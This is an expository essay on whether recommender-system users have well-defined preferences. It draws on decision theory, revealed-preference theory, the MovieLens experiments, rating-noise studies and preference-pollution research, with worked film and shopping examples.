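# Whether recommender system users have well-defined preferences, and what follows when they do not know their own rankings

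## What would it mean for a user's preferences to be well defined?

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items, such as films, posts or products, for a particular user. Streaming services, shops and social media platforms use these systems because they offer more items than anyone could look through. *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems* (Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues, 2015) treats them as tools for helping people make better everyday choices, often by narrowing a very large set of options to a few and leaving the final pick to the person. The usual standard for narrowing the options is what the user wants. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes the dominant account in the research literature, in which a recommender estimates the user's preferences and uses the estimate to recommend items that are good for that user. Khosrowi and Beck think this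 account is defective because the field has no coherent view of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Whether they are right depends partly on what a preference is, and on whether users have preferences of the sort the software is supposed to estimate.

### Four conditions on a ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, which distinguishes it from simply liking something. Enough of these comparisons form a preference ordering, or ranking, of options from better to worse as the user values them. Economists write x ≽ y when a person either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. Strict preference, x ≻ y, holds when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, and indifference, x ~ y, holds when both x ≽ y and y ≽ x.

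For preferences to be well defined, the options must be described along with their circumstances. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the economist's model of choice, points out that people have preferences between options like coffee with breakfast at seven and beer on a hot afternoon, not between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" as such. In the same way, a comedy with friends on Friday and a comedy alone on Sunday are different options, so someone who wants the first but not the second has not changed their mind.

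A ranking is well defined when it is complete, transitive, stable, and independent of framing. Economics textbooks state completeness and transitivity as axioms, but economists more often leave the other two assumptions implicit.

A user's preferences are complete if, for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. For any two films in the catalogue, the user must either prefer one or be equally happy with both. If she has no view about a pair, her preferences are incomplete. People often manage without complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who knows that she prefers A to four other objects and so does not need to rank the other four. A recommender needs more of the ranking than she does if it has to order a whole row of films or find a substitute when her favourite leaves the catalogue.

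Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A user who prefers a documentary to a thriller, and the thriller to a comedy, also prefers the documentary to the comedy. Without this condition, preferences can form a cycle. Someone might prefer the documentary to the thriller for its subject, the thriller to the comedy for its pace, and the comedy to the documentary because it is shorter. Each comparison makes sense on its own, but none of the three films is the best, so a recommender system has no favourite to find. The best-known argument that such cycles are irrational concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, after three swaps she has A again and is thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has already spent,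 and the Stanford entry treats that assumption as controversial.

Stability means that a user's ranking does not change over time while the options stay the same. A user who on Monday ranks the documentary above the thriller for Sunday evening still does so when Sunday evening comes. Economists allow for occasional changes of taste, but *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the usual assumption as one on which preferences are "known and fixed before individuals choose". A well-defined ranking has to be fixed, but the user does not have to know what it is. A person's ranking could stay fixed for years even if they were unable to report it.

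The last condition is that a user's preferences don't depend on how the choice is presented. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, state that rationality requires a preference between options not to reverse when the frame changes. A frame is a feature of the choice situation, such as autoplay or the order of a list, that changes the choice without changing the options. A user who meets this condition and prefers the documentary to the thriller will pick it whichever comes first on the screen. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman call this principle invariance and report that people obey it when they can see that it applies but often violate it otherwise.

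All four conditions depend on how finely one describes the options, so redescribing the options can remove an apparent violation. If "the thriller when the alternative is the comedy" and "the thriller when the alternative is the documentary" are different options, any cycle disappears. If "the thriller at the top of the list" differs from "the thriller lower down", no framing effect violates the conditions. The philosopher John Broome's remedy, which *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* discusses, is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The company on Friday night is clearly such a difference, while position in a list presumably is not. A claim that a user's preferences are well defined therefore already contains a judgement about which differences ought to matter.

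### Utility

A film catalogue is finite, and any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be represented by a utility function u, which assigns each option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. We can construct one by writing the options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and ties on the same line, and then giving the lines any numbers that increase up the page. The documentary, the thriller and the comedy could get 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 7 and −4, because only the order matters. Utility in this sense only represents the user's preferences, so it doesn't measure pleasure or explain why the user picks the documentary.

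To express how much more the user likes one film than another takes further assumptions. The standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose the user is indifferent between the thriller for certain and a draw that yields the documentary with probability p and the comedy otherwise. Then

u(thriller) = p × u(documentary) + (1 − p) × u(comedy).

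If the documentary has utility 1 and the comedy has utility 0, the thriller has utility p. Differences between the numbers are now meaningful, though the zero point and the unit are still arbitrary.

A recommender's predicted rating of 4.2 stars is a forecast of what someone will do or answer. Such scores look much like utilities, but the software can compute them whether or not the user has a ranking for them to represent.

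### Choices, answers and welfare

Evidence about a person's ranking comes from what they do or what they say. Revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from a person's choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. Under the simplest rule, a person who chose x from a set that also contained y ranks x at least as high as y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without any reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Recommender practice still infers preferences from choices, however. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says the dominant evaluation method treats click-through rates and similar measures as the ground truth for user satisfaction. Engagement is the collective term for clicks, watch time, likes and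 session length.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Choice, Preference, and Utility* gives a theorem with two conditions under which exactly one complete and transitive ranking fits a person's choices. The choices must satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference: if the person picks x when y is available, they never pick y and leave x when choosing from another set that contains both. The observations must also cover every set of up to three options. With three films, the sets that matter are the three pairs and the full trio. If we only see someone pick the thriller from the trio, six of the thirteen possible rankings (allowing for ties) still fit, even if people always choose what they prefer.

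Stated preference is what a user says they want when asked, and the kind of judgment they report depends on the question. A user who is asked "The documentary or the thriller tonight?" compares two particular films. A user who is asked "How many stars would you give the documentary?" judges one film by itself, and one who is asked "Do you like documentaries?" judges a whole category. Jameson and colleagues point out that someone can choose between the two films without ever having judged each one separately, for instance by looking only at the attribute they care about most. They would reserve the word "preference" for the specific comparison.

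Users' stated preferences and their behaviour both have known weaknesses as evidence of what they prefer. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) says that users typically cannot state their preferences accurately, even in simple settings, because of cognitive biases. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) treats behaviour as a useful signal but warns against naively reading it as true preference.

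Welfare, meaning how well off the user is, is another separate concept. Philosophers dispute whether satisfying people's preferences is what makes them well off. The standard economic model nonetheless uses the same ranking to explain what a person chooses and to advise on how to make that person better off. Under this model, a recommender that predicts users' choices well would also have learned what serves them, but only if users have a single ranking, know what it is, and know their options.

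### One user and three films

Four things could be true of a streaming service user's preferences among a documentary, a thriller and a comedy.

In case one, the user does not know that the documentary exists. If they came across it, they would immediately recognise that they rank it first, then the thriller, then the comedy. Their preferences are well defined and they know them, but they do not know all the options.

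In case two, the user knows all three films and has read accurate descriptions of each, but does not know which they would enjoy most. Suppose they would again most enjoy the documentary. Another synopsis would not tell them this, because they lack a fact about themselves, not about the film. Jameson and colleagues note that a chooser may know a particular consequence will follow and still have trouble anticipating how good or bad it will be for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of gap uniquely resolvable, meaning that a seemingly incomplete ranking may conceal a complete one, which the person could reach by observation, introspection or inference.

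In case three, the user wants the documentary on reflection but the thriller in the moment, and may know both facts. Ashton and Franklin (2022), who write about preferences over one's own preferences, give the example of a person who enjoys a film but wishes they did not. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the conflict as an impulsive, short-sighted self making decisions that the person's thoughtful self may regret. Stability fails here because the user's ranking of the two films depends on when it is measured.

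In case four, the user has no ranking of these films beforehand and forms one while choosing. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. In the Stanford entry's terms, the gap is multiply resolvable, meaning that it could close in several ways and nothing yet determines which. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* allows that interacting with a recommender may help shape a user's preferences in this way. Jameson and colleagues make a similar point about ratings, comparing them to photographs of a building from different angles, no single one of which shows its true appearance.

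Now suppose the service's log contains one entry, which records that the user picked the thriller. Each of the four cases would produce this entry, so the obvious interpretation, that the user likes the thriller best, may be correct but isn't certain.

| The user's situation | Why they pick the thriller | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Case one: does not know the documentary exists | It is the best film they know of | Showing them the documentary, with an accurate description |
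| Case two: does not know their own ranking | They wrongly expect to enjoy it most | Cheap ways to try the films and learn from the experience |
| Case three: wants one film on reflection, another in the moment | The impulse wins at the moment of choice | Settling which wish should count, perhaps by asking ahead of time |
| Case four: has no ranking until asked | It happened to come first in the list | A way of presenting the choice that can be defended on other grounds, since there is no prior answer to estimate |

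A longer log may not distinguish the cases. Suppose the service keeps the documentary on a page that the user never opens, but records it as available. The user picks the thriller over the documentary, the comedy over the documentary, the thriller over the comedy, and the thriller from all three. These choices satisfy the weak axiom, cover every set that the theorem requires, and yield exactly one ranking, with the thriller first, the comedy second, and the documentary last. The user actually prefers the documentary to the thriller and the thriller to the comedy, so a valid inference from consistent data ranks their favourite film last. A reliable impulse towards thrillers, or a list that never changes its order, could produce equally consistent choices.

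Designers also cannot safely apply the same remedy to everyone. A better description of the documentary does not help a person who already means to watch it but starts the thriller every night. Free samples help someone who has yet to find out what they enjoy. But if someone has no ranking at all, the order of the samples may determine what they come to like, and the designer may mistake this effect for a preference the user already had. One person can also be in several of these positions at once, sure of their taste in thrillers but unsure whether they would enjoy a documentary. Designers therefore have to diagnose each user's preferences for a particular set of options.

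## What do designers assume when users only lack information about the options?

In case one, the user would have ranked the documentary first but did not know that it existed. Standard methods for building recommenders treat every user as if she were in that position. Under this assumption, she has a value for each film, and the software has to estimate those values and show her the films she values most.

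### Filling in the missing ratings

In a table with a row for every user and a column for every film, a few cells contain ratings and the rest are empty. Matrix completion is the task of predicting the empty cells from the full ones. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, quote Gediminas Adomavicius and Alexander Tuzhilin's 2005 definition of recommending, in its most common form, as the problem of estimating ratings for items the user has not seen.

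The usual technique, matrix factorization, gives each user and each film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's numbers by the film's and adds up the results. Suppose two numbers describe each film, and other people's ratings have set them at (1, 1) for the documentary, (1, 0) for the thriller and (0, 2) for the comedy. The user has given the thriller 3 and the comedy 2. Her numbers must then be (3, 1), because 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Her predicted rating for the documentary is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, so the recommender shows her the documentary. Real systems use longer lists and fit the ratings only approximately.

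An empty cell in this table means that nobody has yet observed the user's value for the film. The method cannot represent a user who has no value for it, or whose value depends on when someone asks. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* states this assumption in a deliberately unrealistic starting model, where the match between a user's numbers and an item's equals the user's utility and her preferences never change. The best policy is then to give each user the item with the highest score. The paper gives the joking example of a music service that would play someone's favourite song on repeat forever.

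Ratings are scarce, so many systems instead use clicks and views to measure how much a user values an item. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* warns that people also click on items because they are popular or near the top of the list, and that the recommender itself may have caused both the popularity and the position.

Mechanism design makes the same assumption. This branch of economics studies how to set rules so that self-interested people reveal what an organiser needs to know. In the classic theory, each person has a fixed utility function that only she knows. A central result, the revelation principle, is that if any set of rules can achieve the organiser's aim, so can rules that ask people for their preferences and give them no reason to lie.

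*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* recommends this theory as a framework but explains why its classic form suits recommenders poorly. Nobody could state preferences over millions of items, and answering each question takes some effort. Users often don't know the catalogue well enough to have fully formed preferences, and the recommender may change the preferences they do have. They may also value what an item lets them do more than the item itself, as when someone choosing a camera cares about photographs of her children playing sport. Much of the classic theory deals with lying, but recommender users rarely have much reason to lie, and even those willing to answer truthfully may not know the answer.

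### A user who learns by watching

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, modelled a user who has a fixed value for every item but discovers each value only by consuming the item. They write the value of item n to user i as

x<sub>i,n</sub> = v<sub>i,n</sub> + βv<sub>n</sub>.

Here v<sub>n</sub> is the part of the item's value that all users share, v<sub>i,n</sub> is user i's own taste for it, and β sets how much the shared part matters. If β is zero, other users' ratings don't help predict user i's.

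All these values exist before the user makes her first choice, but she does not know them. For each item she has a best guess, μ, and a variance, Σ, which measures how unsure she is. She chooses the untried item with the highest

μ − ½γΣ,

where γ is her aversion to risk. A user with γ = 0 goes by her best guess alone, while a cautious user will accept a lower guess in return for more certainty. She considers only the present choice, so she never picks an item in order to learn from it.

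After consuming an item, the user knows its value exactly and revises her beliefs about similar items. The model arranges the items in a circle, and the values of items d steps apart have a correlation of ρ<sup>d</sup>. Suppose there are four items, numbered 0 to 3, with ρ = 0.5, and the user initially guesses that each is worth 0, with a variance of 1. She tries item 0 and learns that it is worth 0.5. Her guess rises to 0.25 for the neighbouring items, 1 and 3, and to 0.125 for item 2, which is opposite. Her variance falls to 3/4 for the neighbours and 15/16 for item 2. The neighbours now look better and safer than item 2, so she tries one of them next.

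If item 0 turns out to be worth −0.5, her guesses fall to −0.25 for the neighbours and −0.125 for item 2. Her guess is now highest for item 2, but the neighbours are still safer. A user with γ above 4/3 will choose a neighbour even though item 0 disappointed her. In the simulations, users without recommendations therefore choose from an increasingly narrow range of similar items.

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar compare this user with one who gets recommendations and one who has an oracle. The recommender knows the shared part of every item's value and the user's beliefs about her own tastes, and it combines the two. The oracle knows every x and always recommends the best item left. For a small illustration, let β = 1 and suppose the user is equally unsure about all three films:

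| Film | Shared value | Her guess about her own taste | Her actual taste | Actual total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Thriller | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Comedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without help, she expects the shared value of every film to be 0, so she picks the comedy, which is worth 1. With the recommender's information, she estimates the documentary at 1, the thriller at 2 and the comedy at 1, so she watches the thriller, which is worth 2. With the oracle, she watches the documentary, which is worth 3. She misses the documentary without the oracle because she doesn't know how much she likes documentaries, and the recommender doesn't have that information either.

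In the full simulations, each user consumes 20 of 200 items, and her welfare is the average actual value of those 20. Recommendation raises welfare compared with no recommendation. The gain shrinks as ρ rises, because users then learn more about similar items from what they have already consumed. Welfare with the oracle does not depend on ρ. The shortfall from oracle welfare corresponds to regret in multi-armed bandit problems, which are models of repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. Recommendation also makes users' choices more alike, since everyone gets the same information about the shared values.

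This model implies that an accurate recommendation can be useless. A user who loved the action film *John Wick* already expects to like the sequel and would have watched it anyway. Aridor and colleagues therefore propose valuing a recommendation by how much better the user's choice is than the one she would have made without it. To calculate this, designers need to know what users believe about films they haven't seen, which ordinary ratings don't record.

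### The MovieLens experiment

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) collected such beliefs in a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where people rate films and get suggestions but cannot watch anything. They took each user's 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into trios with similar predictions. They then randomly assigned one film from each trio to a control group, one to an exposure group and one to a recommendation group.

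Films in the exposure group could appear only in a survey. The survey showed a film's title and poster and asked users what rating they expected to give it and how certain they were. Films in the recommendation group could appear in the survey and also among the eight "top picks" on the home page, next to the site's predicted rating. Control films appeared in neither place. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over roughly six months of 2021.

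The researchers' preferred estimate uses only trios from which the user saw at least one film. Users watched 1.2% of the control films in these trios. Exposure raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation raised it by a further 1.8, to about 3.2%. In other analyses of the data, the further effect of recommendation was between 0.6 and 1.3 points.

Aridor and colleagues take the large gap between exposure and recommendation as evidence that recommendations work mainly by informing people. Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film when their expected rating was one star higher, and the least certain users were about 3 points less likely to watch a film than the most certain. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user opened its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%.

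The direct effect on beliefs was weaker. On average, recommendation neither reduced users' uncertainty nor moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It did both only when they had been very unsure to begin with. This comparison probably understates the effect, because it excludes users who found a recommendation persuasive enough to watch the film. However, a top pick also puts the film in front of the user again, one click from its trailer, so some of the 1.8 points may come from easier navigation, which *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?* lists as a separate way recommendations can help shoppers. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), still finds that information matters more than widening the set of films people consider, particularly for less experienced users. *The MovieLens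 Beliefs Dataset* (2024) presents belief data of this kind for designers to use, for example to measure how unexpected a recommendation was.

### Learning from users who disagree

Users sometimes have information that a recommender lacks, and the recommender can then improve by learning from the cases where they don't follow its advice. Komiyama and Noda call this deviation-based learning. Their recommender uses no ratings, only data on whether people follow its suggestions. Their main example is a navigation app that has data on traffic jams but not on every dangerous road. If it recommends an empty road where rocks often fall, local drivers go another way, and the app can infer that something is wrong with the road before anyone has an accident.

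In the model, one route is worth 0 and the other is worth xθ + z. Both the driver and the app know x, the details of the trip. The driver knows θ, the permanent facts about the roads, and the app knows z, the current congestion. The app has only an estimate of θ, written θ̂.

If the app only names the route it thinks is better, it soon stops learning. Once θ̂ is fairly accurate, a driver gains more from the app's knowledge of traffic than they lose from the remaining errors in its map. Everyone follows the advice, so nobody's choice reveals those errors. Komiyama and Noda's remedy is a third message saying that the two routes look about equally good.

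A driver who knows the app's estimate, θ̂, can then work out that xθ̂ + z is close to 0, so the second route is worth about x(θ − θ̂). If x is positive, he takes that route when θ is above θ̂ and avoids it otherwise, so the app can learn from his choice whether to raise or lower its estimate. In one simulation, the extra message cut the welfare loss by 99%.

Komiyama and Noda assume that every user is an expert and that θ is the same for all of them. These assumptions are reasonable for local drivers and rockfalls but harder to justify for films. A user who turns down the documentary because she wrongly thinks documentaries bore her would train the recommender on her mistake.

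### Putting a price on a recommendation

Economists use discrete-choice models to infer from people's choices how much money each option is worth to them. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, apply one to online shopping. A shopper's surplus from a phone is the most she would pay for it minus its price, and buying nothing gives her a surplus of $0. She chooses among the phones she knows about. If the best of these would give her a surplus of $50, and the recommender shows her a phone she didn't know about that would give her $80, the recommendation is worth $30 to her.

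Nobody can observe the most a shopper would pay, so the model has to infer it from purchases. It adds a random term to the surplus of each option at the moment of choice. If that term follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice that keeps the algebra simple, the probability of choosing option j is

exp(u<sub>j</sub>/κ) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(u<sub>k</sub>/κ),

where u<sub>j</sub> is the surplus from option j, the sum covers every option the shopper knows about, and κ sets how random her choices are. The odds between two phones then depend only on the difference in surplus. With κ = $30, a difference of $30 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

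Prices let designers convert these odds into dollar valuations. If a shopper is equally likely to buy either of two phones when one costs $30 more, she must value that one at $30 more. Heymann and colleagues model her valuations with matrix factorization, so they can also estimate them for phones she has never seen. They tested the method only on simulated shoppers because no real data set contains people's true valuations.

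The surplus also depends on whether the random term is a passing taste or a mistake, even though purchases would look the same in both cases. Take the shopper above, with κ = $30 and the options of buying nothing, the $50 phone and the $80 phone. If the random term is a passing taste that makes a phone worth more to her that day, her expected surplus is κ ln Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(u<sub>k</sub>/κ) plus a constant, and learning about the second phone raises it by about $36. If the random term is a mistake, her expected surplus is the average of the u's, weighted by how likely she is to choose each option, and learning about the second phone raises it by only about $26.

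### The case for the assumption

These models define what it means for one recommender to serve users better than another. A designer can measure how far a recommender falls short of an oracle, or how much surplus its recommendations add. If users had no fixed values, neither quantity would exist, and the designer would need another standard to compare recommenders.

Some of the assumption's predictions also hold. In the MovieLens experiment, users' expected ratings matched, on average, the ratings they gave after watching, and their errors were larger when they had said they were less certain. People seem to know fairly well what they will like and how much to trust that judgment, at least for films they go on to watch.

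*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large online experiment in which ratings made consumers better off when consumers agreed about which product was best. When tastes differed, ratings did not help, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did. We should expect this if people have definite values and lack information about which product suits them.

There is also a moral argument for assuming that users lack only information. Under this assumption, if a user picks the thriller over the documentary, a designer can think she chose badly only if she lacked some fact about the films. The designer can give her that fact, but must then accept her choice. A designer who thinks that users don't know their own tastes can dismiss any choice as an error. Companies that profit from what people watch could benefit from that power, so there is good reason to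 make them prove that a user is mistaken before they overrule her.

### Is ignorance of one's tastes just ignorance of items?

In case two, the obvious counterexample, the user has accurate descriptions of all three films and still does not know which she would enjoy most. Defenders of the assumption can reply that she is uncertain about an item's value, and that their models already cover this. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* suggests that some of what is called preference construction is a change in what users know, which lets them apply well-formed preferences differently. Similarly, in the theory behind the MovieLens experiment, users may know all of a film's attributes and still be unsure how much they value a film with those attributes.

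The reply is mathematically correct. Suppose a user who doesn't mind risk can watch either a thriller she knows is worth 3.5 to her or a documentary that is equally likely to be worth 5 or 1. She may love fast documentaries and hate slow ones, but not know which kind this is. Or she may know that it is slow, but not know whether she likes slow documentaries. Either way, the documentary's expected value is 3, so she should pick the thriller.

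But what would help her depends on the source of her doubt. If she is unsure about the film, a synopsis that mentions its pace will resolve it. Half the time she will learn that the documentary is worth 5 and switch to it, and otherwise she will keep the thriller, so her expected value rises from 3.5 to 4.25. If she is unsure about her own taste, the same synopsis leaves her expected value at 3.5.

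She could find out by watching the documentary, at an expected loss of 0.5 tonight. If she would feel the same way about other slow documentaries, what she learns gives her an expected gain of 0.75 the next time she faces a similar choice, which outweighs the loss. The user in the model by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar would never watch it in order to learn, because she considers only the present choice. Models of users who deliberately explore their tastes need additional components.

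The MovieLens experiment provides what Aridor and colleagues describe as suggestive evidence for this difference between trying a film and hearing about it. They found signs that watching a film taught users about similar films, but found no such effect from receiving a recommendation.

A user can sometimes compare herself with similar people instead of trying a film. If people who share her opinions of thrillers and comedies also love slow documentaries, she has some reason to think that she would too. Matrix factorization uses this kind of evidence, which no description of a film contains. But if some part of her taste is unrelated to anyone else's, she will have to watch the film to discover it.

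The reply also obscures the fact that a purchase reflects what the shopper expected to gain, so a discrete-choice model estimates her expected surplus. If the shopper was missing a fact about the phone, the designer can look it up and correct the estimate. But if she was wrong about her own taste, nothing in the catalogue would reveal the error, and it remains in the estimate. The same is true of the user who picks the thriller because she doubts she likes slow documentaries. A recommender that learns from this choice will show her more thrillers, and she will have fewer chances to find out that the documentary was worth 5 to her.

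The reply also works only if the user already has a value to discover. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar's model fixes every value before the user makes her first choice, whereas in case four she has no ranking until she chooses. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* claims only that some apparent construction of preferences is learning, which allows for cases where it is not.

Finally, a user can be certain about her tastes and still be wrong. Someone who is sure that slow documentaries bore her will value this one at 1, see no point in trying it, and report no doubt in a survey. A model that relies on her stated uncertainty will treat her as someone who knows her tastes.

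## How consistently do people report and act on their own tastes?

Researchers have learned more about people's tastes by asking the same question twice, and by changing something irrelevant before people answer, than by asking only once. If a user wrongly believes that slow documentaries bore her, a single answer won't reveal the mistake.

### Rating the same films twice

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early film recommender that ran by email. Users scored films from 1 to 10, and the software predicted their scores for other films from the scores of people with similar tastes. Six weeks after users first sent in their ratings, the researchers asked 100 of them to rate the same list again. Twenty-two replied, and three of these had evidently copied their old ratings. For the other 19, the correlation between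 the first and second ratings was 0.83.

These users' two sets of ratings mostly agreed, but the sample included only people keen enough to rate a long list of films twice. Some may have remembered their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were. A correlation is also unaffected by any change that applies equally to all films, so it would still be 1 if someone rated every film one point lower the second time.

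In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had 118 people rate the same 100 films on three occasions, using a five-star scale. The typical gap between one person's ratings of the same film was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars, depending on how the researchers compared the occasions. People were more consistent about films they loved or hated than about films they felt less strongly about.

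Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked people to rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% gave the same rating every time. About half gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more.

Researchers can remove some of this variation, because it is noise. In a second paper, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate items again and used the new ratings to reduce the noise in the old ones. Standard algorithms then made much more accurate predictions. Re-rating a whole catalogue is impractical, so they also studied how much accuracy improved when users re-rated only some items.

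### The magic barrier

If users' ratings vary at random, even a perfect recommender will sometimes fail to predict them. Researchers call the resulting limit on measurable accuracy the magic barrier.

Hill and colleagues made an early estimate of how accurate a recommender could be when users' ratings are noisy. Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable opinion and some random noise. A correlation of 0.83 between two sets of ratings by the same users then means that 83% of the variation in ratings comes from stable opinions. Both sets contain noise, but a recommender that knew the stable opinions would face noise only in the ratings it was trying to predict, so its predictions could reach a correlation of √0.83, or about 0.91. The software's predictions reached 0.62, so noise was not yet the main limit on its accuracy. The ratings of two well-known film critics reached 0.22.

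Later work mostly measures accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE). To calculate it, one squares the difference between each prediction and the actual rating, averages the squares, and takes the square root. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, write user u's rating of item i as

r<sub>ui</sub> = μ<sub>ui</sub> + ε<sub>ui</sub>,

where μ<sub>ui</sub> is the rating the user would give on average if asked many times, and ε<sub>ui</sub> is noise that averages zero. The best possible recommender predicts μ<sub>ui</sub> every time. Its remaining error is the magic barrier,

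B = √(Σ p(u,i) × Var[ε<sub>ui</sub>]),

where p(u,i) is the probability that the next rating comes from user u for item i.

Suppose a user's ratings of three films vary as follows, and she is equally likely to rate any of them:

| Film | Her rating on a given day | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 3 or 5, equally likely | 4 | 1 |
| Thriller | Always 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Comedy | 2 or 3, equally likely | 2.5 | 0.25 |

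A perfect recommender predicts 4, 3 and 2.5. Its RMSE is √((1 + 0 + 0.25)/3), or about 0.65 stars, and no recommender can do better in the long run.

The barrier also makes good recommenders hard to tell apart. Suppose recommender A misses each of her averages by 0.3 stars and recommender B misses each by 0.1. The square of each recommender's error adds to the square of the noise, so A's RMSE is about 0.71 and B's is about 0.65. A's error is three times as large as B's, but its RMSE is only 9% higher. A designer who gets the RMSE on old ratings below 0.65 has probably fitted the recommender to the noise.

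In a small test, noise may even determine which recommender scores best. Jasberg and Sizov show that the barrier varies each time users give their ratings. If every rating has noise with standard deviation σ, the barrier calculated from N ratings has a standard deviation of about σ/√(2N), or about 0.03 stars when σ = 0.65 and N = 200. When they scored three artificial recommenders against successive rounds of trailer ratings, their order changed from round to round, and the recommender that predicted each user's average rating did not always come first.

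Estimating the barrier requires repeated ratings, which few services collect. Said and Bellogín used a study in which 306 users of the German site Moviepilot gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated. For each pair of ratings, they estimated the variance as a quarter of the squared difference. The usual unbiased estimate is half the squared difference, so theirs should understate the barrier by a factor of about 1.4. But they also counted any real change of taste between the two dates as noise, which pushes the estimate up.

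They also found a rough way to identify noisy users without asking anyone to rate a film twice. Users whose ratings varied a lot within a genre, or among films for the same audience, tended to contradict themselves more when they rated a film again. The correlations were modest, at about 0.4 in magnitude for their best measure. Varied ratings can also reflect stable tastes, since a person who loves fast documentaries and hates slow ones will give documentaries very different ratings even if she never changes her mind.

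The magic barrier assumes there is an average rating to predict, but any set of answers has an average. If someone with no opinion of a documentary rates it at random between 2 and 4, her ratings will average about 3, and the formula treats that 3 as her taste. Consistent ratings don't prove that she has a taste either, because she might have picked 3 at random the first time and repeated it from memory.

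### Displayed ratings change what people report and pay

The noise in this model averages out to zero, but a number on the screen can push everyone's answers in the same direction, and collecting more answers will not cancel out that shift.

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, showed people predicted ratings as they rated films. Users' ratings moved towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate, although users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions. They were rating films from memory, so they might have relied on the prediction because their memories were vague.

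Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review experiments, many of them their own, on how predicted ratings affect the ratings people give. In the basic design, researchers show people a predicted rating for a TV show, which they have raised or lowered at random. People then watch the show and rate it straight away. On a five-star scale, raising the prediction by one star raises the average rating by about 0.35 stars. The researchers found similar effects for films, songs and jokes. Poor memory is unlikely to explain the effect for TV shows, because people rate the show just after watching it.

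Predicted ratings also affect how much of their own money people are willing to spend. In another set of experiments, participants saw a predicted rating for a song, had to listen to a sample, and then named the price they would pay, up to 99 cents. Raising the prediction by one star raised this price by almost 20%. Participants can't simply have copied the number they saw, because the prediction was in stars and the price was in cents.

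The average rating from other users affects people's own ratings about as much as a personal prediction does. Showing people both doesn't double the effect, and the personal prediction seems to have more influence. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying predictions, and none removed the effect completely, though graphics caused smaller shifts than numbers. A list of top recommendations with no ratings attached caused no detectable shift, so the bias seems to come from seeing the rating itself, not from learning that the system recommends the item.

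It is less clear what these results show about people's tastes. Someone who expects a good show may enjoy it more, in which case her rating is accurate and the prediction has changed her experience. Or she may know how much she enjoyed it but not whether that deserves three stars or four, and use the prediction as a guide to the scale. The second explanation fits the finding that shifts are larger when the prediction and the answer are in the same format, but it does not easily explain the song prices.

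A user may also treat the software's prediction as evidence about her own taste. After hearing part of a song, she may be unsure whether she will still like it next month. If she believes that the software has data on how similar people reacted, it is reasonable for her to move some way towards its prediction. A person who knows that her judgement is unreliable would therefore shift in the same way as a person who has no opinion at all.

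### When the shifted ratings become training data

Recommenders often learn from ratings users give after seeing a recommendation. Adomavicius and colleagues call the recommendation's influence on those ratings "preference pollution". This influence makes the recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would have given a documentary 3 stars, but the recommender predicts 5. If her rating moves 0.35 stars toward the prediction for each star of error, she reports 3.7. The recommender was wrong by 2 stars, but its recorded error is 1.3.

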